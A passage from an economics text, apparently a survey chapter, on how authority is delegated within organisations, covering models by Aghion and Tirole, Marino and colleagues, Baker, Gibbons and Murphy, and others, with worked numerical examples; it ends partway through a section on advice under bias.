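A board that receives the file on an acquisition a week before the vote has little time to study it. To analyse deadlines, Aghion and Tirole let the principal start investigating only once the agent has proposed a version of a product. The product earns nothing before launch and becomes obsolete at time T. Between launch and T, it earns the principal B per unit of time if she has found and launched her own favourite version, or an expected αB if she launches the agent's version without knowing more.

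She has to choose a stopping time S. If she has learned nothing by then, she rubber-stamps the proposal. Let h(S) be the rate at which she makes discoveries at that point, given that she has made none so far. It falls over time, because the easy checks come first. With r as her discount rate, the best stopping time satisfies

(14) α = (1 − α) × h(S) × [1 − exp(−r(T − S))]/r

The left side is the profit she forgoes by waiting a moment longer to launch the agent's version. The right side is her chance of learning something in that moment, multiplied by the gain from having her own version for the rest of the product's life. Both sides are divided by B. If the left side is larger at the start, she approves without looking.

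A new calculation shows how strong the effect can be. It ignores discounting, so that the last factor becomes T − S, and sets h(t) = 1/(1 + t), with time in months. At a congruence of 0.5, a principal whose product will sell for a year investigates for up to five and a half months, and in 15 per cent of cases she still knows nothing when she approves. If the product will sell for three months, she investigates for at most one month and approves knowing nothing half the time. If it will sell for a month or less, she does not investigate. Greater trust also shortens the investigation, and at a congruence of 0.8 she investigates the one-year product for at most 1.6 months and the three-month product not at all.

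An agent who knows that the boss would choose a different project might hold his proposal back until she has little time to check it. The drawback for him is a later launch, because each month he waits shortens her investigation by less than a month. An agent whose project suits them both has no reason to wait, so a late proposal may make the boss suspicious and lead her to check it more closely. Aghion and Tirole mention this possibility without modelling it. They also leave out the effect of urgency on the agent's own search, so their result on urgency covers how closely the boss checks proposals, not how good the proposals are.

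### Performance pay

The agent in the basic model receives a fixed wage. Suppose instead that he earns a bonus w whenever the principal's profit is B, and that only two projects are worth considering, so that α is the probability that the same one is best for both. If u(w) is the value he places on the bonus, the conditions for the two efforts become

(15) (1 − αe)(B − w) = g_P′(E)

(16) (1 − E)[b + αu(w)] = g_A′(e)

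The bonus gives the agent another reason to look for a project. It also leaves the principal with a smaller share of the profit, so she investigates less. Both effects increase his real authority. In the worked example, with a congruence of 0.8 and an agent who values money at its face value, a bonus of 0.1 raises his effort from 0.59 to 0.69 and lowers her probability of becoming informed from 0.26 to 0.20. The share of cases in which his proposal decides the outcome rises from 43 to 55 per cent. Her payoff stays at about 0.54.

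Equation (16) holds only while the subordinate values the bonus less than his private benefit. If he values it at least as much, he always recommends the principal's favourite project. By the model's definition, he then has more real authority than ever, but he chooses what she would have chosen. When α is small and the bonus is too low to change his recommendation, she does best to offer none, because his extra effort seldom produces a project she likes.

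Aghion and Tirole apply the result to the business historian Alfred Chandler's account of General Electric in the 1980s. The corporate office ran the long-established businesses through budgets and bonuses and gave them little attention. It was closely involved in aerospace, aircraft engines and medical equipment, where performance was harder to measure. This pattern fits the argument about pay, but it fits less well with Aghion and Tirole's advice that a principal should keep the decisions she knows best from experience, since headquarters presumably understood its oldest businesses well.

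### Several superiors

Dividing ownership among n equal partners weakens each one's reason to investigate, because she bears all the effort of her own investigation but receives only 1/n of the benefit. But n people might now find something out, and the agent can count on getting his way only if they all fail. Which effect is larger depends on how quickly the effort of investigating rises. In the worked example, replacing one owner with two lowers the probability that either owner is informed from 26 to 21 per cent, and the agent works a little harder.

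Aghion and Tirole also describe the opposite case, in which each owner can learn a certain amount without effort but can't learn more however hard they try. If each owner has a 20 per cent chance of becoming informed, moving from one owner to five raises the chance that at least one is informed to 67 per cent, and the agent's effort falls from 0.64 to 0.26. A large board can therefore give a chief executive more freedom than a single owner would if its members rely on one another to read the papers, and less if reading them is easy up to a point.

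Superiors may also want different things, as do a company's marketing and manufacturing sides, two ministries, or the creditors of a bankrupt firm. The rules for reaching a decision then matter a great deal. If every superior can veto a proposal, conflict among them makes a veto more likely and gives each a reason to investigate for herself instead of trusting the others' recommendations. If they must agree unanimously to intervene, a single ally is enough to protect the agent. If they decide more collegially, he may be able to play them off against each other.

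### When overruling costs something

So far, the subordinate has gained control because his boss did not know enough to object. Under contingent delegation, the subordinate can start work without approval, and even a boss who knows enough to object may let the choice stand because reversing it is expensive.

Suppose the principal and the agent are both informed and want different projects. The agent's project is worth nothing to the principal. Hers is worth 2 or 10 with equal probability, and reversing a project that has already started costs her 5. If he needs her approval before he starts, she always picks her own project and gets 6 on average. Under contingent delegation, he can start without her approval, but she can reverse his project afterwards. She leaves it alone when hers is worth 2, because reversing it would cost more than she would gain. When hers is worth 10, she reverses his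 and is left with 5, so her average is 2.5. If she has given away the right to decide altogether, she gets nothing.

| Arrangement | What an informed principal expects | How often the agent's project survives |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | 6 | Never |
| Contingent delegation | 2.5 | Half the time |
| Full delegation | 0 | Always |

The boss is 3.5 worse off under contingent delegation than under prior approval. She loses 1 because she no longer makes the small improvements, and 2.5 because she has to pay to make the large ones. The 2.5 need not be a loss to the two of them together, since Aghion and Tirole note that it may be a transfer, such as a golden parachute.

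In return, the boss gets more initiative from the agent. If she becomes informed half the time and they never want the same project, an agent who has found his favourite would complete it in 50 per cent of cases under prior approval, 75 per cent under contingent delegation and 100 per cent under full delegation. His extra effort helps her only if he sometimes finds a project she values too. If his projects are always worthless to her, as in the cases counted in the table, she should insist on prior approval.

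The effect of the reversal cost depends on its size. At a cost of 1, the boss would overrule the agent in both cases, and he would be no safer than under prior approval. At a cost above 10, she would never overrule him. Only a cost between 2 and 10 would lead her to overrule him in one case but not the other. The agent may be able to raise this cost himself, for instance by signing contracts early, so that his project is already expensive to cancel when she first looks at it.

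### Quitting and disobeying

Part of what a principal loses by overruling an agent comes from the agent's response. If the division manager resigns when headquarters cancels his project, and replacing him costs 5, headquarters is in the same position as the principal above and will accept the smaller loss. Aghion and Tirole mention that a right to quit arises naturally in their model if the principal's favourite project can hurt the agent badly. They do not consider an agent who stays and ignores the order.

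*Disobedience and Authority* (Marino, Matsusaka and Zabojnik, 2006) models the many bosses who cannot do the work themselves, such as a dean who can prescribe how professors should teach but cannot teach all the classes. A job takes two periods, and the agent chooses between two actions in each. The right action brings the principal H and the wrong one brings her nothing. The agent gets a private benefit b from the action he prefers, which is also the right one with probability α. The principal can pay to find out which action is right and then order the agent to take it. If he disobeys, she can only dismiss him after the first period. Dismissal costs her s_P to find and train a successor, who will share her preferences with probability γ, and costs the agent s_A to find another job. Both value second-period payoffs at a fraction δ of first-period ones.

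In the version without bonuses, her orders work only if two conditions hold:

(17) s_P < γH

(18) s_A > (1 − δ)b/δ

The boss can enforce an order if her threat to dismiss the worker is credible and strong enough to make him obey. A worker who disliked the first order will do the wrong thing again if she keeps him, so a successor is worth γH more to her, and the threat is credible if replacing him costs less than that. If he disobeys, he gets b now and loses s_A later. If he obeys, he gets nothing now but keeps the job, and in the second period, with no further dismissal to fear, he can do as he likes and get b. With H = 20, γ = 0.5, b = 15 and δ = 0.9, she can enforce an order if replacing him costs her less than 10 and he would lose more than about 1.7 from dismissal.

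If condition (17) fails, the boss leaves the decision to the worker even though she could find out what is right and he could not. If only condition (18) fails, she may still give an order that she expects a dissenting worker to ignore, because she learns from his refusal whom to replace. The version published in 2010 presents this as an extension of the concept of real authority, which now requires both a boss who knows enough to give the order and a worker who is willing to follow it.

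Marino and colleagues use the two conditions to explain why professors control their own hours and dress, even though they know no more about these matters than the dean does. They quote George Shultz, who had been a US cabinet secretary, a company executive and a dean. He said that in business you give an order and expect people to carry it out, in government you hope they will, and in a university you give no orders.

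The same paper tests the theory on two surveys of American organisations, from 1996–97 and 2002, in which managers and personnel officers rated how much choice workers had in doing their assignments. In both surveys, workers had more choice where the firm found it harder to replace them. In the earlier one, they also had more choice where the firm had given them training that other employers would value, which makes losing the job less frightening. The later survey did not separate this kind of training from other kinds, and its estimate for training was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Neither survey measured how much the workers knew. People who are hard to replace often know things their boss does not, so one would expect the same results if firms simply delegated to better-informed workers.

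### How disobedience changes the predictions

Once a worker can disobey, bonuses can either reinforce or undermine his boss's threat to dismiss him, depending on the cost of replacing him. If he is cheap to replace, the threat and a bonus for doing what she wants may together enforce an order that the threat alone could not. Pay then reduces his control, whereas in Aghion and Tirole's model it increased his control. If he is expensive to replace, bonuses undermine the threat, because she could keep him after he disobeys and pay him b to comply in the second period, which leaves her H − b. With the numbers above, the highest replacement cost at which she would still dismiss him falls from 10 to 5. If replacing him costs 7, she would therefore no longer dismiss him once bonuses are available, and she may be worse off than if she could not pay them. Marino and colleagues suggest that this may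 be why many organisations use few bonuses.

Their model also gives another reason to limit team size. A firm may easily dismiss one person, but few can dismiss everybody. Suppose a boss is willing to dismiss at most two people and gives an order that each worker dislikes with probability one half. If all who dislike it rebel, a rebel in a team of three has a 92 per cent chance of losing his job. In a team of four, the chance is 81 per cent. If workers give in only when the chance is at least 85 per cent, she can control three people but not four, and adding the fourth can turn full obedience into a general revolt. She could prevent this by announcing in advance the sequence in which she would punish people, if they believed her.

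Both this argument and the one about overload imply that people in large teams have more control over their work, but they differ on whether this benefits the boss. An overloaded boss wants her subordinates to use their freedom to search for projects, while the boss of a rebellious team knows what she wants done but cannot get the team to do it.

Patience has opposite effects on delegation in two of the theories. In the disobedience model of Marino and colleagues, a worker who cares little about the future has little reason to obey, so firms in distress and firms in shrinking industries should delegate more. In Baker, Gibbons and Murphy's model, only concern for the future stops the boss from taking back a decision she has delegated, so impatience should lead to less delegation. Marino and colleagues reconcile the two by applying their own model to decisions that only the worker can carry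 out and the other model to decisions that take effect without him, perhaps including some promotions.

### Half-hearted work

A worker can follow an order to the letter and still make it fail by working without conviction. Zabojnik (2002), in *Centralized and Decentralized Decision Making in Organizations*, shows that it may cost less to motivate a worker on his own idea than on his manager's if he is "liquidity constrained", meaning that he has too little money to put any of his own at stake. One intuitive reason is that a bonus for success attracts a worker less if he doubts the method. His manager must then promise a larger bonus, and she cannot recover the difference by charging him for the job in advance. She may therefore do best to let him choose the method even if she is better informed. The conclusion also holds if the two can sign more elaborate contracts based on what each reports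 to the other, unless such contracts cost nothing.

Aghion and Tirole's claim that an informed principal simply picks her favourite project depends on their assumption that the agent will carry out whatever she picks, however little he likes it. If he would do a project he dislikes badly, she may do better to approve his. For example, her project might be worth 10 if he does it well but only 4 if he does it badly, while his own is worth 5 because he will work hard on it. An informed principal who expects him to do hers badly should then approve his.

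Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2009), in *Optimal Dissent in Organizations*, find that a boss can benefit from a subordinate's reluctance to carry out projects he dislikes, which their 2005 working paper calls "passive resistance". In their model, a decision maker who has information about the projects selects one, and an implementer who may have none carries it out. Each has a personal preference among the projects. Suppose a chief executive likes acquisitions and her deputy prefers to build new plants. If she orders an acquisition merely because she enjoys them, he will work on it half-heartedly and it will probably fail. She therefore has reason to order one only when the evidence for it is strong. Since he knows this, he can take her order as a sign that the evidence is strong, which gives him some reason to work harder on it.

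Landier and colleagues weigh these benefits against the implementer's loss of motivation when he has to carry out a project he dislikes. The benefits depend on the boss having good information that she might otherwise ignore, which his resistance makes her use. In Aghion and Tirole's model, by contrast, a principal would lose no such check on herself by making her agent's preferences more like her own, because she always chooses what is best for her and the project's success does not depend on whether he believes in it.

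### Open disagreement

A boss and her subordinate may want the same result and still disagree about how to reach it. Van den Steen, in *The Limits of Authority*, studies people with "differing priors", who knowingly start with different beliefs, so each thinks his or her own decisions are better. A subordinate free to follow his own plan therefore expects more from his work, and he works harder if effort is more productive when the decision behind it is right. This is a reason to delegate even if neither party has private information or selfish aims. But several subordinates who each follow their own judgement may get in one another's way, so a boss who needs them to coordinate has to accept some loss of motivation.

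In Van den Steen (2010), *Interpersonal Authority in a Theory of the Firm*, a manager can get employees to follow a plan they think is wrong because the firm owns the assets and pays them in a way that depends little on results. An engineer who receives a share of the profits and believes his manager's design will fail expects to lose money by building it. If he earns a fixed salary, she bears the loss if the design fails, so he can build it despite his doubts. Ownership of the assets matters because an employee who refuses an order may lose access to the things he needs for his work.

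On this account, paying a subordinate by results makes him harder to command. Aghion and Tirole also predict that it gives him more control, but in their model this happens because the boss supervises him less. Marino and colleagues predict the same for employees who are expensive to replace, and they cite a 2006 study by Moers in which better financial incentives were associated with more delegation to managers. Since managers are usually expensive to replace, the finding fits all three theories. A firm that introduced bonuses for workers it could easily replace would provide a better test, because only Marino and colleagues predict that the bonuses would lead the boss to give those workers more orders.

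## Reputation as a substitute for a transferred right

When a boss overrules one subordinate, the others may hear about it and put less work into their own proposals. Aghion and Tirole observe that superiors try to build a reputation for not intervening too often, or for intervening only when they have good reason. They sketch how this could work, without developing a full model, for a superior who deals with a series of agents. Some of the projects she would not have chosen do her no harm, while others would cause her a loss. If she replaced every project that was not her favourite, later agents would search less, and she would lose more from this than she gained by getting her way. A patient superior who expects to deal with enough agents can therefore do better by overruling only the harmful projects.

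The principal then uses her authority in important matters and chooses not to use it in the rest. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from rubber-stamping, because she knows which project she would prefer and still approves the agent's. If she had only one decision to make, she would overrule him if she was informed.

### A promise to approve everything

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, model such promises in full. They argue that a boss can only lend decision rights, so she has to delegate through a relational contract, an understanding that no court enforces and that both sides keep because they would lose future cooperation by breaking it.

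In their model, a subordinate searches for projects, and any project he proposes would bring him X_H. With probability p it would also bring the boss a gain, Y_H. Otherwise it would bring her Y_L, which is negative. Suppose that she can see which it is before she decides. Let V_C be the joint payoff the two can expect in each period if she approves only the projects she gains from, and V_D their joint payoff if she approves everything. She can keep a promise to approve everything if

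(19) V_D − V_C > −rY_L

where r is the discount rate between one decision and the next. By overruling a bad project she avoids a loss of −Y_L now. But the subordinate will no longer believe her, so in every later period the two will get V_C instead of V_D. This future loss is worth (V_D − V_C)/r today, and she keeps her word if it is larger than what she would save.

The following numbers are a new calculation from the model. Let X_H = Y_H = 1, and let the subordinate pay a² to find a project with probability a. With p = 0.6 and Y_L = −0.5:

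- If the boss approves only good projects, he chooses a to maximise 0.6a − a², which gives a = 0.3. The joint payoff is V_C = 0.3 × 0.6 × 2 − 0.09 = 0.27.
- If she approves everything, he maximises a − a², so a = 0.5. The joint payoff is V_D = 0.5 × (1 + 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.5) − 0.25 = 0.45.
- Breaking the promise saves her 0.5 once and costs the two of them 0.18 in every later period. She keeps it as long as r is below 0.18/0.5, or 36 per cent.

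The condition counts the subordinate's gains as well as the boss's because she can capture his gains by paying him less. Of the total gain of 0.18, only 0.02 comes to her through better projects, and the other 0.16 is what the freedom is worth to him. If a fixed pay scale prevented her from lowering his salary, she would keep her promise only at discount rates below 4 per cent. A ministry with rigid salary grades should therefore find it harder to delegate by promise than a firm that negotiates pay individually.

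With p = 0.9, the promise holds only up to 13.5 per cent, so closer interests make it harder to keep. A subordinate who shares most of his boss's aims expects her to approve nearly everything, and a promise to approve the rest raises his effort only from 0.45 to 0.5. A bad project, though rare, still lowers her payoff by 0.5. In the example, however, the limit peaks at 37.5 per cent when p is one half, and below that point closer interests make the promise easier to keep. In the initiative model's worked example, by contrast, the principal gained most from delegating to an agent whose aims were close to hers, but there she transferred the right for good and so was never tempted to take it back.

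How often decisions come up matters as much as patience. A boss with a yearly discount rate of 10 per cent can keep the promise at p = 0.6 if there is one project a year. If there is one every five years, her discount rate from one decision to the next is 61 per cent and the promise fails. All else equal, a promise should therefore protect a division's yearly choice of suppliers better than its rare acquisitions.

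### Letting a bad decision stand

A boss who keeps such a promise will sometimes approve a project that she knows will harm her. In the example, a bad project leaves her 0.5 worse off and the subordinate 1 better off, so the two still gain jointly. But she may also approve a project that leaves them jointly worse off, by 0.2 if Y_L is −1.2. V_D is then 0.31, still higher than the 0.27 they get if she approves only good projects, because the promise makes the subordinate search so much harder. She keeps the promise as long as the discount rate is no higher than about 3 per cent. An outsider who examined only her decision to approve the bad project might conclude that she was weak or uninformed.

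### When the subordinate's record is at stake

Now suppose that the boss learns what a project does for her only after she has approved it. She has to decide from the average. If a typical proposal would benefit her, she approves it, and the subordinate can get any project through. She would like him to propose only those that are good for both of them, and he is the one who has to resist temptation. If he proposes a bad project, he gains X_H now but loses his reputation for using his influence responsibly, and she goes back to rubber-stamping. The two can sustain responsible use of authority if

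(20) V_C − V_D > rX_H

V_C and V_D change places because the subordinate's restraint has the same effect as an informed boss rejecting bad projects. With p = 0.8 and Y_L = −3, a proposal is worth 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 to the boss on average, so she would rubber-stamp it. V_C is 0.48 and V_D is 0.35, a difference of 0.13. Since X_H is 1, the subordinate behaves responsibly up to a discount rate of 13 per cent.

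He would not propose only good projects for the sake of his influence alone. Leaving salary aside, his payoff is 0.16 if he does and 0.25 if he proposes everything, so the boss has to pay him to be selective. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, giving up an immediate gain of 1 must bring him at least 0.05 in each later period, so she has to raise his salary by at least 0.14. She can afford this because his proposals are worth 0.32 to her if he is selective and 0.10 if he is not.

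The result is different if she would otherwise reject everything. If Y_L is −5 instead of −3, she would lose 0.2 on a typical proposal, so after a breach she would stop approving projects. The two would then lose the whole 0.48, and the subordinate would behave responsibly up to a discount rate of 48 per cent. She can trust him more when his bad projects are worse, because his influence then depends entirely on his record.

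### How better information can hurt both sides

In the first example, with p = 0.6 and Y_L = −0.5, suppose the discount rate is 50 per cent and the boss cannot judge proposals in advance. A proposal is worth 0.4 to her on average, so she approves them all, which gives the subordinate the full incentive to search. Leaving salary aside, she gets 0.20 and he gets 0.25. The firm then installs a reporting system that shows her each project's effect before she decides. At this discount rate, she cannot keep a promise to ignore what she sees. The subordinate expects her to reject bad projects and searches less, so her payoff falls to 0.18 and his to 0.09.

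As in the initiative model, the boss would gain here by knowing less. Baker and colleagues add that information tempts the boss to break promises, but that a patient boss can resist. If the discount rate is below 36 per cent, the boss can install the reporting system and still let the subordinate's choices stand.

Information is still valuable when bad projects are bad enough. With p = 0.8 and Y_L = −3, an informed boss gets 0.32 before salary instead of 0.10, and the joint payoff rises from 0.35 to 0.48. The subordinate's payoff falls, but the boss could compensate him and still be better off.

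### Selling the assets

If V_D is greater than V_C but the discount rate is too high for (19) to hold, both sides want the boss to delegate, but neither can rely on her to do so. She can then delegate only by selling the subordinate the assets he works with. In the first example, with a discount rate of 50 per cent, the pair get 0.45 after a sale and 0.27 if they stay in one firm.

Gibbons, Baker and Murphy (2022), in *From Incentives to Control to Adaptation*, illustrate the choice with a company that owns a product-development lab. The lab always wants the company to market its inventions. Some inventions add to the company's sales, and others take customers from its existing products. Gibbons and colleagues distinguish full empowerment, under which the company promises to market every invention, from limited empowerment, under which it refuses only the most harmful ones. Limited empowerment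 closely matches Aghion and Tirole's idea of intervening in important matters.

A new calculation shows why the limited promise can be better. As before, any product is worth 1 to the lab, and finding one costs a². With a new product, the company gains 1 with probability 0.6, loses 0.5 with probability 0.3, and loses 3 with probability 0.1.

| What the company markets | Lab's effort | Joint payoff | Most the company could save by breaking its promise |
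|---|---|---|---|
| Only products it gains from | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0 |
| All but the most harmful | 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.5 |
| Everything | 0.50 | 0.325 | 3 |

If the company can never sell the lab, it can keep the limited promise at discount rates up to 27 per cent, but it can keep the promise to market everything only at rates up to 1.8 per cent.

If the company can sell the lab, its promises become less credible. After a breach, it could sell the lab, which would then market everything, and the two would together get 0.325 instead of 0.27. Breaking the limited promise therefore reduces their joint payoff by only 0.08 per period, so the promise holds only at discount rates up to 16 per cent. The promise to market everything fails at any discount rate, because a sale after the breach would give the two exactly what the promise gave them. They lose nothing by this, because the company can sell the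 lab at the outset. The 36 per cent in the first example also depends on the two staying in one firm after a breach.

Gibbons and colleagues report a similar result for bonuses. Even a mediocre formal contract can make every informal bonus scheme impossible, including ones that would work better than the contract, because with the contract in place the firm loses less by breaking its promise.

A promise can also support good decisions after a sale. Once the lab owns its products, it might agree not to market the most harmful ones. It would be tempted to break its word whenever it found one, because marketing it would bring the lab 1. With the numbers above, this agreement can be sustained at discount rates up to 8 per cent, half the limit for a company that keeps the lab. Between 8 and 16 per cent, the pair can therefore have limited empowerment only if the company stays the owner. Above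 16 per cent, they do best to sell the lab and let it market everything. If the milder harmful products cost the company more than 1 instead of 0.5, the company would be more tempted than the lab to break its word, and the agreement would be easier to sustain with the lab as owner. Gibbons and colleagues argue that ownership should be arranged to make the promises the two sides want to make as easy as possible to keep.

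Dessein and Holden's *Organizations with Power-Hungry Agents* also connects the difficulty of delegating with the size of firms. In their model, managers enjoy deciding for its own sake, and no contract can cover either a decision or its delegation. A superior who knows too little may then refuse to delegate only because she likes to decide. One remedy is to remove the top layer of the hierarchy and break up the organisation. The stronger people's taste for power, the smaller and less integrated organisations become.

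Selling the assets to a subordinate is drastic, and a subordinate with little money may not be able to pay for them. Large firms may also have an option between a promise and a sale. *The Contractual Governance of Transactions within Firms* objects that economists studying dealings between units of one firm have concentrated on authority and informal agreements, and argues that contracts between units can make their rights clearer and more credible. If such contracts bind top management in practice, the claim that a boss can only lend authority is too strong. But if management can rewrite the contract or replace the head of the unit, the contract is closer to a carefully drafted promise.

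A sale gives security only because a court will protect the new owner. In *Governance and Management of Autonomous Organizations*, Ferreira and Li (2026) study self-governing organisations that cannot rely on outside parties to enforce contracts, so every contract must either be self-executing or rest on the value of the relationship. They show that such an organisation cannot fully combine autonomy, decentralisation and efficiency, and that its best governance structure is centralised.

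### Promises with a ceiling

The models so far have the principal approve or reject a single project. When the decision is an amount, such as a budget, she can promise to accept anything up to a limit. Alonso and Matouschek (2007), in *Relational delegation*, call this threshold delegation. In their model, a long-lived principal deals with a series of agents who each stay for one period. Each agent knows something she does not and wants an action that differs from her ideal by a constant k, his bias. She hears his recommendation before deciding, and she can always break her promise to follow it.

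In a new example, the right budget for a project is equally likely to be any amount between nothing and 1 million. Each manager knows the right figure but wants 300,000 more. The principal's loss is the square of the error, measured in millions. If her promises were binding, she would do best to accept any request up to 700,000. A manager who asks for 600,000 reveals that the right budget is 300,000, so the principal is tempted to cut his request in half. She has no such temptation when a manager asks for 700,000, because the right budget could then be anything from 400,000 to 1 million, with an average of 700,000.

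Cutting a revealing request gains her 0.3², or 0.09. If later managers then tell her nothing useful, she must choose 500,000 every time, which raises her expected loss per period from 0.054 to 0.083. She therefore keeps her promise if the discount rate is no more than about 33 per cent. If the managers wanted 400,000 more than the right budget, and she set the ceiling at 600,000, she would keep it only at rates up to about 5 per cent.

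In this example, closer interests make the promise easier to keep, whereas in Baker and colleagues' model they made it harder when p was above one half. The results differ because the two models measure closeness differently. A higher p means that boss and subordinate disagree less often, but the boss loses just as much from each disagreement. A smaller bias reduces her loss from each disagreement, and so her temptation to overrule.

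Alonso and Matouschek first treat the principal's ability to commit as given and then derive it from her patience. They find that when the agent's bias is small, threshold delegation is best for almost any distribution of the unknown facts. Under other conditions, the principal should centralise and give the agent no discretion. They also find that outsourcing the decision can be best only if she is impatient enough, which agrees with the argument for divestiture.

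### Authority earned and lost

In the models above, a subordinate's freedom stays the same until someone breaks a promise. In many firms, though, a person's authority grows or shrinks with their record. *Power dynamics in organizations* (Li, Matouschek and Powell, 2017) studies a principal who has the formal authority to choose a project and an agent who alone knows which projects are available. Each gets B from their own favourite project and a smaller amount, b, from the other's favourite. The agent's favourite is always available, but the principal's is available only with probability p. She cannot pay the agent to recommend her favourite, so she rewards him with more say in future decisions.

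At the start, the principal accepts whatever the agent recommends, on the understanding that he will recommend her favourite option whenever it is available. Li and colleagues call this cooperative empowerment. If he recommends his own favourite, she cannot tell whether hers was unavailable or he passed it over. She therefore has to reduce his prospects a little each time he recommends his own favourite, and improve them each time he recommends hers.

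The proofs in the paper's online appendix let the reader follow the agent's position step by step. In this new example, B = 3, b = 2 and p = 0.5, and both sides value the next period's payoffs at 0.9 of this period's. If the agent can currently expect an average of 2.4 per period from the relationship, recommending the principal's favourite raises this to 2.44, and recommending his own lowers it to 2.33. After nine recommendations in a row in her favour, he can expect the full 3, so he may choose his own favourite for ever. After five in a row in his own favour, he is close to losing her trust, and each further one carries a chance of about 11 per cent that she will never again approve anything except her own favourite.

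Li and colleagues prove that cooperative empowerment always ends after a finite time. Depending on the history, the agent ends up either free to choose as he likes or allowed to carry out only what the principal likes best. For some values of the payoffs, he may also lose his say altogether. In the example, the principal earns 2.5 per period on average while he cooperates, 2 once he can choose freely, and 1.5 if she restricts him, so she ends up worse off whether he has succeeded or failed. An honest agent has about a 3 per cent chance of finding five times in a row that her favourite is not available, and his position then worsens as much as if he had cheated.

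*The Burden of Past Promises* (2014), an early draft by Li, Matouschek and Powell, explains why the principal postpones these final rewards and punishments instead of handing out small ones along the way. Giving the agent a free hand or ignoring his information makes her worse off, but withdrawing a reward she has only promised, or cancelling a punishment she has only threatened, does not. As long as the reward and the punishment both lie in the future, she can motivate him without loss to herself.

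The draft shows that the decline depends on two obstacles. If a patient principal could see which projects were available, or could pay the agent a bonus whenever he chose her preferred project, she could keep the cooperation going indefinitely. The bonus works only if the agent can in effect pay for his job in advance. If he has too little money for that, cash motivates him no better than control does, and sometimes worse. The argument therefore fits a salaried division head better than a partner who can buy into the business.

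The draft compares this with Apple in the 1990s, where engineers used to autonomy resisted managers who wanted to cut costs and speed up production. Kellogg Insight's *How the Wrong Team Can End Up with Too Much Power* (2017) applies the published model to the Sears catalogue, which was losing large sums by the early 1990s. Analysts had urged the company for years to put the money into its shops, but the catalogue division had earned so much power in its good years that the leadership could not overrule it. In an extension of the model, a new opportunity may be visible to everyone, yet the principal takes it up late or never because doing so would break her promise to the agent, even if she would have taken it up at the start. Neither case tests the theory. The leaders of Sears may have hoped the catalogue would recover, and applying the model would require evidence that they had promised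 the catalogue's managers independence.

### An adviser who builds trust in order to exploit it

In all these models, the principal knows what her subordinate wants. Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) instead considers a principal who is unsure whether her adviser is a friend, who shares her aims, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. She has to make a series of decisions of varying importance, and the adviser knows the right choice each time. A friend tells her the truth. An enemy may also tell her the truth for a while, to keep her trust until a decision is important enough to be worth losing it by lying.

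A simplified version with two decisions shows when the enemy waits. On each decision, the principal gains the stake if she chooses correctly and loses it if she doesn't, while an enemy's gains and losses are the reverse of hers. The stake is 1 on the first decision and 3 on the second. She thinks it 80 per cent likely that her adviser is a friend, so she starts by following his advice. If an enemy lies at once, he gains 1, but she then knows he is an enemy and ignores him. If he tells the truth first, he loses 1 but keeps her trust, then gains 3 by lying about the second decision. This leaves him with 2, so he tells the truth first. A friend would have done the same, so she still thinks him 80 per cent likely to be a friend when he deceives her.

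With a second stake of 1.5, honesty would bring the enemy only 0.5 in total, so he lies immediately. With two decisions, he waits to lie only if the second stake is more than twice the first. The principal can therefore learn a good deal about an adviser from decisions nearly as important as the one she is about to make, but very little from trivial ones. For example, if a new finance director has been honest about the office lease, that is little evidence that he would be honest about a merger.

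Sobel's adviser has a reason to protect his reputation even though both sides know which decision is the last. In Baker and colleagues' model, the subordinate would have no reason to believe the boss's promises if both knew this. On the final decision, the boss would overrule any project she disliked, and the subordinate would expect this whatever she had done before. She would then gain nothing by keeping her word on the second-to-last decision, and the same reasoning would apply back to the first. An executive with a fixed retirement date is therefore less able to delegate by promise, unless her successor inherits her reputation or her subordinates think she may be someone who always keeps her word.

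### Would they really stop cooperating?

The limits on the discount rate assume that one broken promise ends the arrangement for good. But ending it hurts both sides, and a boss who has just overruled a project might suggest that they forget about it and start again. If the subordinate always agreed, the boss would have nothing to fear from breaking her promise, and he would have no reason to believe it in the first place.

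A payment can solve the problem. Suppose that in the first example, at a discount rate of 10 per cent, the boss has to pay the subordinate 1.8 before he will trust her again. This is the present value of all future gains from the promise, so the breach costs her as much as a permanent breakdown would, but the two can go on cooperating. If she can bargain him down to half that value, the highest discount rate at which she keeps her promise falls from 36 to 18 per cent. Her promise is therefore more credible if she would have little bargaining power after breaking it.

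A boss's promise is harder to sustain if her subordinates cannot tell when she has broken it. A promise to approve everything is easy to check, since any refusal is a breach. But Aghion and Tirole's boss intervenes only in important matters, so her subordinates have to judge whether a rejected project would have done serious harm. In the example of the company and its lab, suppose the lab sees each refusal but cannot tell whether the product was among the most harmful ones. If the lab tolerated every refusal, the company would reject whatever it disliked. If the lab ended the arrangement after any refusal, the company could keep its limited promise at discount rates up to 22.5 per cent, compared with 27 per cent when the lab can tell the difference. But the arrangement would then last only 22 periods on average, even if the company never broke its word. If the lab ended the arrangement after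 only half of the refusals, it would last twice as long, but the company could keep its promise only at discount rates up to about 11 per cent.

A company that can show the lab why it rejected a product avoids much of the damage to its reputation, so it has a reason to explain its refusals even when it has no duty to. Hard evidence, such as sales figures from a test market, is more convincing than an executive's feeling about the brand.

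Subordinates may also misjudge how much the boss values the relationship. *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (2012) models a principal who privately knows how well she could do elsewhere. If she has the bargaining power, she wants to appear more dependent on the relationship than she is, so that the agent will believe her promise of a large payment and work hard for it, and she then breaks the promise. By the same logic, an executive who already has another job offer could promise to let her division heads make their own decisions, then overrule them on the first one that matters to her.

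## Taking advice, delegating, or delegating within limits

A manager knows the right size for a budget but wants a larger one. His boss can ask his opinion and set the budget herself, leave the decision to him, or let him choose within limits. He already has his information, so the effort to become informed, which was central to the initiative model, does not matter here at first. The two also deal with each other only once, so neither has a reputation to protect.

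Economists often compare the three options in one standard example, the same one behind the budget ceiling discussed earlier. The right budget θ, called the state, is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 1 (in millions, say), and only the agent knows it. If the budget is y, the principal loses (y − θ)². The agent wants θ + k, where k is his bias, and loses (y − θ − k)². The principal cannot pay him to be honest. If she ignored him, she would choose 0.5, and her average loss would be 1/12, or about 0.083.

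### Why advice becomes coarse

Let k be 0.1, and suppose the principal believes whatever the agent reports. If the right budget is 0.4, the agent reports 0.5 and gets what he wants. If the principal expects this and subtracts 0.1 from every report, he reports 0.6. She cannot rely on a precise figure, because he would always gain by adding a little to it.

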